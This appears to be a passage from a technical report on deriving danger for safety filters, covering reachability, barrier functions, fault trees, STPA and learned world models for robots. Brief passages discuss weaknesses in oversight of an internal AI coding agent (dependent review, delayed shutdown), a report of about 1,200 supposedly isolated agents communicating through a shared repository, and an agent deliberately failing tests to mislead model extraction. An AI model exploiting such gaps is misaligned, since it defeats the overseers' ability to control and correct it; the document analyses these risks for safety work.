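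Nakamura and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, based on V for the present state. While V is above zero, the ordinary controller acts; otherwise, the filter takes the action that leads to the highest V. This works when V changes little from one step to the next, as in their driving simulation, where steps lasted only 0.05 seconds. On the coarse grid, the filter would act too late. At speed 3 with five free cells, V is still 2, so the filter would let the driver continue into a state from which a crash is certain.

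### Bounded disturbances

Real roads and real weather don't follow f exactly. The usual remedy is to add a disturbance d, which can take any value within a stated bound, and to assume the worst one:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d))}

The minimum over d is taken after a is chosen, so the disturbance in effect responds to the action. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that whatever the pilot does, one of the winds within the bound will be the worst for it, even though wind doesn't actually react to the pilot. In one of the paper's examples, the disturbance is another aircraft. The failure set contains all positions in which the two aircraft are within five miles of each other, and the unsafe set contains those from which the second aircraft could bring them that close whatever the first one does.

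Suppose the road on the grid is slippery, so the vehicle may slide one extra cell in any step it begins in motion. Stopping from speed 3 takes three such steps, so the vehicle now needs six free cells instead of three. Gaps of three, four and five cells are now in the unsafe set, although the vehicle would stop in time on many runs.

The filter's safety and usefulness both depend on the bound. If the vehicle can slip two cells per step but the bound is lower, it may need nine free cells, while the filter will compute that six are enough and let it reach speed 3. A very high bound can make the filter safe but useless. If the model allows for ice on which the brakes never work, V is negative for every moving vehicle, however large the gap, and the filter accepts only a parked vehicle. Measurements can help to set the bound, as in Feng and colleagues' train example.

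Other road users are harder to bound than ice, because a driver who wanted to cause a crash usually could. In 2017 the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that it has since built into its automated-driving systems. The rules assume that other drivers stay within the limits of reasonable driving, rather than doing the worst they could. When one car follows another, the rules assume that the car ahead brakes no harder than a stated maximum, and that the following car responds within a stated time, may speed up until it responds, and then brakes at least as hard as a stated minimum.

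Suppose two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s. The car behind takes one second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car behind travels 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is 56.5 metres. If the car ahead could stop instantly, for example by hitting a fallen tree, the gap would have to be 81.5 metres. Assuming that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s² reduces the required gap to about 48 metres but does not make the road any safer.

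The word "responsibility" in the name is accurate because a car that follows these rules can crash only if somebody or something breaks one of the assumptions. This result is useful to courts and insurers, and it lets automated cars move in heavy traffic, but it is weaker than showing that the car stays out of the unsafe set whatever happens.

### Computing cost and control barrier functions

The traditional way to compute V is to store its value at each point on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, a car described by its gap and speed has 10,000 states, which is few enough to compute easily. A model with six variables has a trillion states, and each further variable multiplies the number by 100. This exponential growth is the main practical limit on reachability analysis.

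Bansal and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this problem. For some systems, engineers can split the model into smaller ones that share a few variables and combine the results without error, as researchers have done for drone models with six and ten variables. For others, they can treat some variables as disturbances, which makes the computed unsafe set larger but ensures that it still contains every unsafe state. A neural network can also learn to approximate V without a stored grid, though its errors may give V the wrong sign at an unsafe state, so that the state is classified as safe.

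Control barrier functions avoid solving for V altogether. In the account by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, an engineer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or more inside a region meant to be safe and negative outside it. The controller may then take only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for instance k times h for some positive number k. While h is large, it may fall quickly. Near zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the system never crosses the boundary.

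For a car that can brake at up to 8 m/s², a suitable h is the gap minus the stopping distance. At 20 m/s with a gap of 35 metres, h is 10 metres, and with k set to 1 per second, h may fall by at most 10 metres per second. If the car coasts, h falls by 20 metres per second, which is too fast. If the car brakes fully, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays the same. Braking at half strength, 4 m/s², makes h fall by 10 metres per second, which is exactly the limit. With a gap of 45 metres the filter would require no braking, and with 25 metres it would require full braking.

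At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to what the driver wants among those that satisfy the condition. Ames and colleagues set this up as a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. The filter doesn't need a grid because it checks only the car's current state.

The hard part is finding h. The gap alone can't serve as h, because at 20 m/s it shrinks by 20 metres per second however hard the car has just started to brake, so near the obstacle no action satisfies the condition. If h is valid, states where it is zero or more are safe according to the model, but some states where it is negative may be safe too. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that reachability analysis finds the largest safe set. A barrier function can cover a much smaller set and so stop the system from taking harmless actions.

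A team working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a filter of this kind on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. The filter, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), used a model with eight variables, far too many for an ordinary grid. The onboard computer simulated one backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, instead of using an explicit formula for h. If the aircraft could complete the turn without breaking a limit, the filter treated its current state as safe. As the predicted margin shrank, the filter blended the pilot's commands with those of the backup turn.

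Over five flights and 14 tests, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace every time. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the model treated the control system's response as a simple delay and the real response is more complicated. The filter also began to intervene rather far above the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues suggest a better backup manoeuvre as one remedy, which makes sense because another manoeuvre may still work where this turn fails. The model also left out wind, and we can't tell from 14 tests in one month how much that would matter in a storm.

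### Fault trees

Engineers also derive dangerous situations without equations of motion. One method, the fault tree, dates from American missile programmes of the early 1960s. An analyst starts with an accident and asks what could cause it, then asks the same about each cause. Causes are joined by an "or" gate if any one of them is enough, and by an "and" gate if all of them must occur together. If the analyst knows how often the basic parts fail, they can use the tree to calculate the probability of the accident. When failures are rare, the probability at an "or" gate is roughly the sum of the probabilities of its causes.

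The probabilities of failures joined by an "and" gate can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Suppose a car can't stop if its main brakes and its emergency brakes both fail, and each fails on one trip in 1,000. Multiplying gives one trip in a million. But if one in ten of each system's failures comes from a shared power supply, both fail together on one trip in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. The correct calculation multiplies the probability that the first system fails by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. That second probability is about one in ten here, and testing each system separately would never reveal it.

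Safeguards around AI systems can share causes of failure too. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an AI coding agent used inside the company that develops it. The person reviewing the agent's code also reads the agent's explanation of it, so they may confirm what the agent meant to do without judging what the code does. This makes the review less independent of the agent than it looks. The same internal policies also set the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds, so pressure to work faster can loosen all three at once. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates, as if they failed independently, would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that all of them fail.

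Carlucci and colleagues decided against using fault trees. They object that the method traces accidents to parts that fail, whereas some accidents come from the way working parts interact.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst then asks whether it could cause a hazard if the controller

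- fails to take it,
- takes it when it isn't needed,
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these might happen and writes requirements to prevent them. Like reachability analysis, the method works backwards from harm and assumes the worst surroundings, but people do the search, using the four questions to avoid skipping cases.

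In Carlucci and colleagues' diagram, a safety team oversees the software engineers and the coding agent that change the company's code. One of the control actions is the safety team's command to shut the agent down. Asking the third question, Carlucci and colleagues found a case in which the command arrives after the agent has done something harmful. They say this could happen if the team sees the need to act but has to wait for approval, or if the warning sits in a queue before it reaches the team. Nothing has broken in either case, so a search for failed parts would miss both. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how much an agent can do in that time, and the researchers raise this question about a 30-minute monitoring delay.

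These problems are possibilities derived from a diagram of a generic company, which Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents. They have not confirmed that the problems occur at any real company, and they acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. STPA lacks the repeatability of reachability analysis, in which two programs that solve the same equation for the same model will get the same unsafe set, apart from rounding.

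This method is also hard to apply to a neural network, which has no separate parts to put in the diagram. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RL-STPA*, where they studied a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. They divided its mission into phases, used the four questions to list what could go wrong in each, and then ran experiments to find out when those failures occurred. In calm air the drone got past a single tree in all 20 attempts. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55 per cent at 9 m/s and 40 per cent at 18 m/s. They concluded that the drone had been trained with too little wind.

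They also concluded that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, provided the obstacles resemble those in its training. That conclusion is generous, because a 95 per cent success rate means one failure in 20, and even in calm air the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 25 centimetres. Twenty successes in 20 tests are also compatible with a true failure rate of more than 10 per cent. The analysis was useful for choosing what to test, but there were too few tests to support a claim of safety.

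### Wrong measurements and missing variables

A filter with a perfect model can still fail if it is wrong about the present state. If a sensor reports three free cells when there are two, the filter on the grid will wrongly compute that the vehicle can stop. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) points out that adding a fixed safety margin is a poor solution. The error in the state estimate changes as the robot moves, so a margin that is large enough at one moment may be too small later. A margin that is always large enough makes the robot needlessly cautious wherever its sensors work well.

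One approach includes the uncertainty in a robot's estimates as part of the state. The model then predicts how the uncertainty will grow or shrink as the robot moves, and the unsafe set changes with it. In simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a filter treated the estimates as exact, and the robots were less cautious than with equally safe fixed margins. The guarantee limits the chance of a collision at each moment, so the chance over a whole journey can be higher than that limit.

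The added realism makes the computation much larger. A simple model of a car has two variables for position and one for direction. If the car has to estimate all three, the new state has nine variables, made up of the three estimates and six numbers that describe how uncertain they are and how their errors are related. With 100 values per variable, the grid would grow from a million states to a million million million, so Paudel and Borquez train a neural network to approximate V. Adding any missing variable to a model multiplies the size of the grid in the same way, which is one reason engineers leave variables out.

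While a system is running, engineers can sometimes detect that its model has left something out. Bansal and colleagues describe a drone that learned to fly under the protection of a safety filter based on a simple model, which treated the drone as a point mass. The filter intervened when the drone approached the unsafe set or when new measurements no longer agreed with the model. When the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance, the drone retreated safely.

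This works when the omission disturbs something the filter already measures, as an unexpected gust disturbs a drone's motion. It helps much less with a channel that nobody thought to watch. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be fully isolated from one another communicated through a shared software repository, which was not designed to keep its users apart. A safety analysis that considered one isolated agent at a time could have been correct at every step and still have left out everything the agents did together.

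## Which approach should generalise better, in theory?

A harm classifier and a world model can each be right about every test case and wrong about the next one. Learning theory gives reasons to expect either one to generalise better than the other, depending on what data the developer has and what changes between training and use.

### Avoiding the harder problem

The classic argument for direct learning comes from *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999), which advises readers with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Suppose each case has 100 measurements, and the safe and unsafe cases each follow a bell curve in 100 dimensions. One way to separate them is to estimate both curves and then work out where unsafe becomes more likely than safe. Describing the curves takes 10,300 numbers, which capture the average of each measurement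 and how the measurements vary together. The boundary has only about half as many coefficients. Calculating it from the curves also involves inverting large matrices, which can magnify small errors. According to Vapnik, this method seldom succeeds when there are many measurements, and practitioners usually settle for a straight boundary with about 100 coefficients.

A safety label is a single yes or no. A world model that predicts a car's next camera image also has to predict shadows and billboards, even though predicting them correctly doesn't help determine whether the car is safe.

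Vapnik's advice assumes that both methods have the same data, which often isn't true in safety work. Every hard stop on an empty road provides data on how a car responds to its brakes, whereas labelled collisions are rare, so a developer may have far more data for modelling the car, the supposedly harder problem. Vapnik's theory also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, so it doesn't cover a classifier trained only on dry roads and then used on a wet one.

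### Generative and discriminative classifiers

The advice does not always hold even for ordinary classification. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared two methods that both draw a straight boundary. Logistic regression is discriminative, meaning it adjusts the boundary directly to fit the labels. Naive Bayes is generative. It estimates how often each feature occurs in each class, such as how often the word "purify" appears in harmful and in harmless requests, and then uses Bayes' rule to compute which class is more likely.

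With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it finds the best straight boundary. Naive Bayes may find a worse one because it treats the features as independent within each class, so if two words nearly always appear together, it counts the same evidence twice. But with n features, naive Bayes can get close to its own best accuracy after a number of examples proportional to log n, whereas logistic regression may need a number proportional to n.

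The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. With m examples in each class, the chance that a particular frequency is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02m). With 100 features there are 200 frequencies, and 450 examples per class are enough to get all of them within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 features, 680 examples per class are enough, whereas the number that logistic regression needs could grow a hundredfold.

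Small errors in many frequencies can still add up to a wrong classification, so the proof needs further conditions. The main one is that a fixed share of the features carry information about the label. The evidence then usually favours one label so strongly that small errors can't change the result. A request that is harmful because of one word in a thousand would not meet this condition.

In Ng and Jordan's experiments on standard datasets, naive Bayes was often ahead when examples were few, and logistic regression caught up as the number of examples grew, as predicted. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) notes that Xue and Titterington challenged these findings in 2008, but also that a study of neural text classifiers found the generative ones more accurate on small samples. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) derives similar results from weaker assumptions.

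These results concern how much data a classifier needs. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) instead tests classifiers under distribution shift, and reports that modern generative ones consistently did better than discriminative ones on image and text benchmarks. The proposed explanation nearly reverses Vapnik's argument. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once some convenient feature, such as the word "kill", predicts the labels. A generative one has to model the whole input, and this apparently wasted effort may keep it from relying on such a feature.

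This supports derivation only indirectly, because a generative classifier models what harmful requests look like, whereas a world model predicts what happens after somebody answers them.

### An exponential gap, with conditions

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, allows a closer comparison. Model-free methods learn directly which situations or actions are valuable, while model-based methods learn how the environment responds and then plan. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that model-based methods can need exponentially fewer trial runs than model-free ones.

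Their example is an environment described by many variables, each of which depends on only a few others. With 20 variables that can each take four values, the environment has over a trillion possible states. But if each variable depends on just one variable at the previous step, 320 probabilities are enough to describe what an action does. For tasks that last H steps, the number of runs the model-based method needs grows only as a polynomial in H. The corresponding figure for model-free methods is about 2^H, which is over a billion for 30 steps. With far fewer runs than that, a model-free method will, in at least one environment of this kind, have at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a strategy that falls short of the best by more than half of the maximum reward.

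The model-based method starts with large advantages in this comparison. It is given a set of candidate models that includes the true one, along with which variables influence which and what earns a reward. The model-free method only needs its candidates to include the best value function or strategy, which is a weaker assumption. It is also restricted by definition to using the scores that its candidates assign to each situation, and Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of candidates can get around the result. They also prove that, without some such structure, even model-based methods can need exponentially many runs. They cite work that suggests there is almost no gap between the two methods in environments small enough to list every state in a table.

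So the theorem mainly shows how much it helps to know an environment's structure correctly. If a developer leaves out an influence, such as a channel through which supposedly isolated agents can communicate, the candidate models do not include the true one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### How model errors build up

Even a good model makes small errors, and these accumulate when it predicts many steps ahead. Theorists often measure the error of a single step by total variation, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. If this error is at most ε at every step, the predicted probability of failure within H steps is off by at most Hε. With an error of 1 per cent per step, the prediction over 50 steps could therefore be off by up to 50 percentage points. Fifty steps of 0.05 seconds last only 2.5 seconds, the time a car takes to stop from 20 m/s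 when braking at 8 m/s².

We can see why by running the model and the real system side by side, matched as closely as possible. If they are together before a step, they have at least a 99 per cent chance of staying together after it. They can disagree about whether a failure occurs only if they separate, and the chance of that within 50 steps is at most 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 per cent. The simpler figure of 50 per cent is too high because it counts some runs as separating more than once.

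Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this reasoning to derive the best possible bound of its kind and give an example that reaches it. In a version of that example, a system has a 1 per cent chance at each step of failing permanently, and the model omits this possibility. The model predicts no failures in 50 steps, but the true probability of failure is 39.5 per cent. To predict that probability to within one percentage point, a developer would need to keep the one-step error to about 0.02 per cent.

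The usual result, the simulation lemma, covers tasks with no fixed end. It multiplies each reward by γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay, so that only about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, then

error in predicted value ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

Errors in predicting what happens next are multiplied by roughly the square of the horizon, because the chance that the model has made a wrong prediction grows with time, and a wrong prediction affects every later step. Errors in judging how good or bad a situation is are multiplied only by the horizon.

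For example, suppose a system earns 1 for every step without a failure, and γ is 0.98, so no value can exceed 50. With a 1 per cent error in the dynamics, the ordinary lemma allows an error of up to 24.5 in the predicted value, and Lobel and Parr's tighter formula allows up to 16.4. An error of 0.01 in the rewards adds at most 0.5. If γ is 0.995, the same error in the dynamics gives a bound of 398 under the ordinary lemma, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 200. The tighter formula gives 133.

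All these figures are worst cases. Real errors may cancel out, or affect only things that don't matter for safety. A safety filter also takes fresh measurements at every step, so its errors build up only over the time it looks ahead.

Total variation can also be a poor measure of error for physical models. If a model predicts a gap of exactly 20 metres and the true gap is 20.001 metres, the total variation is 1, the maximum, although the prediction is off by only 1 millimetre. Measuring errors as distances avoids this, but how fast they grow then depends on the system. With a new error of 1 millimetre at every step, the prediction can be off by 5 centimetres after 50 steps if the system neither enlarges nor shrinks existing errors, and by 1.16 metres if it enlarges them by 10 per cent per step.

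### How a classifier's error changes

A classifier that gives its verdict in one go has no steps over which errors can build up. Its corresponding problem is distribution shift. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known bound for this in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010):

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + D + λ

D measures how much the inputs differ between old and new cases. Two classifiers of the type being trained may disagree at different rates on old and new cases, and D is the largest difference between those rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the error rates on old and new cases that a single classifier of that type can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of that type can be accurate on both.

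The wet road shows how a large λ can allow errors even when the inputs don't change. Suppose all cars approach at 20 m/s, the classifier sees only the gap, and 30 per cent of gaps are between 25 and 50 metres whatever the weather. A classifier trained on dry roads makes no errors there. D is zero because the gaps are the same on wet roads, so a developer who compared only the inputs would find no problem. But for 30 per cent of approaches the right answer is "safe" on a dry road and "unsafe" on a wet one, so any classifier's error rates on the two roads add up to at least 30 per cent. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 30 per cent on wet roads, which is this classifier's actual rate.

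The two bounds call for different data:

| Quantity | What a developer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Classifier's error on old cases | Labelled old cases |
| D | Old and new cases, without labels |
| λ | Labelled cases from both conditions |
| Model's one-step error, ε | Recordings of what follows each action in the new conditions, without safety labels |
| Number of steps, H | A judgement of how far ahead the decision has to look |

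Derivation has the practical advantage that we can measure ε without examples of harm. For example, a few hard stops on an empty wet road would expose a wrong braking figure without any collisions.

However, the bound depends on the largest error over all states and actions, which no finite set of recordings can establish. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma that uses the error on the recorded data, plus a term for how far the behaviour being evaluated departs from the recorded behaviour. Years of gentle driving, for instance, may show very little about how a car brakes at the limit of its grip. A learned model is therefore also subject to distribution shift, which is likely to be worst in emergencies.

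### Three kinds of change

Derivation has its clearest advantage when the dynamics change but the idea of harm stays the same, as on the wet road. The developer only has to update the model and recompute the unsafe set, whereas some of a classifier's labels become wrong.

Learned world models can miss such a change too, because they can learn shortcuts. In most recordings, cars with their wipers on take longer to stop. A model that used the wipers to predict stopping distance would do well until the rain stopped but the road was still wet.

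Derivation also does well when people add a new kind of harm that the model can already predict. Suppose the car is carrying a patient with a spinal injury, and braking harder than 3 m/s² now counts as harm. The stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25 metres on a dry road to about 67, and the developer gets the new unsafe set by adding one line to the specification. A classifier would need new labels for many of its cases. But if the new concern is noise near a hospital and the model has no variable for noise, someone has to extend the model first. Derivation helps even less when the harm lies in the text itself. If a company forbids insults, its chatbot filter only has to recognise them, so forecasting their consequences adds little.

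Neither approach is inherently better at handling a change in how the system observes its surroundings. Moving a camera can cause errors in both a classifier trained on images and a world model that predicts them. A stopping rule based on distance and speed will still work after the move, once someone retrains the part that estimates those quantities from the camera, and so will a classifier that takes distance and speed as inputs.

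### Modelling only what matters

A world model f only needs to predict a next state with the same value as the true one, because f appears in the reachability equation only inside V(f(s, a)). For example, if a model puts a car a metre too far to the left on an empty road, the unsafe set doesn't change as long as both positions have the same value at every round of the computation.

In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues turned this idea into a general principle, which they called value equivalence. They start from a set of strategies and a set of functions that assign values to states. Two models are value equivalent if, for every pairing of a strategy with a function, a planner that updates the values by one step gets the same result from both models. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero takes a similar approach. Its learned model predicts rewards, values and good moves, and doesn't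 have to reproduce the board or the screen.

Requiring a model to be accurate only for chosen sets of strategies and value functions is a sensible middle course between Vapnik's advice and a full simulation, because the developer solves only as much of the general problem as the decision requires. However, the resulting model is less flexible. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, and when the sets are small, a model can qualify and still be badly wrong about anything outside them. For example, a model trained only to predict collisions may have discarded information about the forces on the passengers, and then it can't be reused to protect the patient. Developers therefore need to decide early which harms they might want to add later.

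### Do capable agents contain world models anyway?

The contrast between the two approaches would matter less if direct training produced a world model regardless. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is so for a certain kind of agent. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, including either-or combinations. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules don't change. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability p that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

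√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method estimates p, the probability that an action succeeds in a given state, by making the agent bet. The agent's goal is to try the action in that state n times and get either at most r successes or more than r, and its first move must commit it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent will bet on "more than r" when r is low and switch to "at most r" as r rises. If n is 100 and it switches when r is around 30, then p is about 0.3.

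An agent this capable must therefore have learned a model of the world, even if it was trained without an explicit one. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the model recovered from them was still fairly accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

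*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. It also showed that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error then shrinks faster as goals get longer. The extension to hidden states is limited because its goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if goals referred only to what the agent observes. For example, an agent to which every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about how the states are connected.

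A more serious gap for safety is that the agent need not know much about rare events. If an agent has a δ of 0.1 and can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals, the formula limits its error to about 7 percentage points when p is 0.3. When p is 0.001, the permitted error is 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability. Such an agent can be highly competent and still have little idea how likely a rare accident is. The theorem also covers only new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge, because the agent must know which variables cause which. For example, it might need to know that water on the road lengthens the stopping distance and that running the wipers doesn't.

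None of this applies to a harm classifier, which pursues no goals and gives one verdict at a time. The nearest case in the paper is an agent that optimises only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information about the environment's probabilities, because it can pick the action most likely to work without estimating how likely that is. A good classifier may have learned something about consequences, as probes of language models suggest, but the theorem gives no reason to assume so.

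Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent plans with a model of the world, only that its behaviour contains the information needed to build one. Extracting that model is a lot of work because the procedure estimates transition probabilities one at a time. The small test environment had up to 2,000 of them, but one with a million states and ten actions has up to ten trillion. The procedure also relies on the agent trying to succeed at every test goal, so an agent that deliberately failed some could make the extracted model misleading. Richens and colleagues hope that better extraction methods will make such models useful for safety.

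## Can robots derive danger from a world model they have learned?

Extracting a world model from a trained agent is laborious, so robotics researchers who want one for safety usually train it directly on recordings of the robot. They can then apply reachability analysis to harms that are too complicated to describe in equations. For instance, an engineer can write equations for how a car moves, but would struggle to write them for a soft bag folding in a gripper while the sweets inside begin to slide.

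### From recordings to an unsafe set

Nakamura and colleagues, who ran the block-lifting experiment, call their method a latent safety filter. A latent is the compressed internal representation that a learned world model makes from its observations. In their simplest experiment, the latent is a list of 544 numbers that replaces a camera image and a car's heading.

The researchers first train the world model, which consists of an encoder that turns each new observation into a latent and a transition model that predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action. This training needs no safety labels, and even random or clumsy behaviour is useful because it shows what many different actions lead to. For a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles, they recorded 1,300 sequences. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in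 150 it spilled sweets on the table.

Next, a person labels failures that have already happened. Spilt sweets stay spilt, so the labeller only had to find the first frame of each sequence that showed a spill. The lead author labelled all 1,300 sequences in about two and a half hours. A small classifier then learns to give each latent z a score ℓ(z). Its loss adds max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe example and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for a failure, where δ is a small positive number. The loss reaches zero when every safe example scores at least δ and every failure scores −δ or less.

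In the last step, a program derives the unsafe set by solving the reachability equation, with the classifier's score as the margin and the transition model in place of equations of motion. A grid over 544 variables would be too large to compute, so a neural network learns to approximate V by trial and error inside the world model. Each practice run starts from a real recorded observation. In the car experiment, runs last only 25 simulated steps because longer ones can drift into latents unlike any in the recordings. The program also discounts the future very slightly, which gives the equation a single solution and rules out the spurious ones.

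The same process produces a backup policy that chooses the actions with the highest V. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent that would follow each proposed action, and the backup policy takes over if that latent's V is too low.

The failure set comes from people's labels, and the computer derives the unsafe set from it. Nobody labelled a bag that was still full but certain to spill, or demonstrated how to rescue one. However, an error in the world model, the classifier or the approximation of V can put the boundary of the unsafe set in the wrong place, and Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

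### A car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

Their first test used a simulated car that travels at a constant 1 m/s and can steer but not brake. It must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a collision can become unavoidable well before contact. Because the car has only three variables, they can compute the correct unsafe set on a grid for comparison.

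The latent filter, which worked from images, scored an F1 of 0.984 at classifying states. A second filter, trained in a similar way but given the car's true position and the true failure boundary, scored 0.987. The image-based filter passed about one in 70 unsafe states as safe, compared with one in 20 for the other filter, but it raised more false alarms. From 250 starting points where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the image-based filter's backup policy succeeded 240 times and the other filter's succeeded 246 times. Learning everything from images therefore reduced performance only slightly, at least in a world so simple that 2,000 random drives could cover most of it.

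The block-lifting task was harder. The robot's training had rewarded it for lifting the green block and penalised it for toppling a red one, but it still toppled one in 18 of 50 attempts (36 per cent). With the filter, this fell to 10 (20 per cent), and the robot lifted the green block safely in all the other attempts. With so few attempts, the true size of the improvement is uncertain, and the filter's failure rate is still far from the theoretical ideal.

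For the test on a real arm, the researchers used demonstrations to teach the robot an unsafe behaviour, lifting the Skittles bag from the closed end. A hidden seal kept the sweets in during the demonstrations. With the bag open and without the filter, the robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85 per cent of the contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four of 15 runs. Three of those spills were a single sweet, and the fourth was about a quarter of the bag.

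A filter can always prevent spills by stopping the robot from doing anything, so the researchers also tried it on a robot that had learned to lift the bag properly. That robot dropped one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. When a person drove the arm by remote control, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end but only slowed a side-to-side swing.

The researchers trained the filter on one red Skittles bag on a wooden table. It still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black tablecloth, but failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the transition model had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. As on the wet road, the dynamics had changed but the failure labels remained correct, so the filter needed recordings of the new bags more than new labels.

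### Safety critics

A robot can also learn the risk of future failure from experience, without a separate world model. A safety critic is a network that estimates this risk for a given state and action. One method of this type is SQRL, which Krishnan Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the version that Nakamura and colleagues tested, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards

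c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if a failure is happening now and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose a block tips and then falls. The critic first learns a risk of 1 for the fallen block. The tipping state just before it then gets a risk of γ, and the state before that gets γ². The risk spreads backwards from the labelled failures, much as it does in reachability analysis.

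This puts safety critics between direct learning and derivation. As with a latent safety filter, people label only failures that have already happened, but the critic compresses everything it learns about consequences into one number, so a developer can't isolate what it learned about how blocks fall to correct it or reuse it for a different harm.

That number also mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. If γ is 0.95, a certain failure ten steps away scores 0.60, the same as a 60 per cent chance of immediate failure. This makes it hard to choose a cut-off for intervening. V has a natural boundary at zero, although Nakamura and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.4 in the block task to allow for errors. The table shows their results with two cut-offs for the critic.

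| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, cut-off 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, cut-off 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

This experiment compares two training objectives. The critic used the same world model and failure classifier as the latent filter, and trained on the same kind of simulated steps, so the comparison can't show what a world model adds or whether using one works better than learning from labels.

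Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) came closer to testing that in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their simulated robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They trained one filter only on recorded steps, using the world model's latents but none of its predictions, with a penalty that discouraged high values for actions missing from the data. Across 1,000 starting positions, the robot failed 41 per cent of the time without a filter, 33 per cent with the filter trained on recorded steps and 30 per cent with the latent safety filter. The difference between the two filters could easily be due to chance, so training inside the model had added little, if anything.

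### World models in safe reinforcement learning

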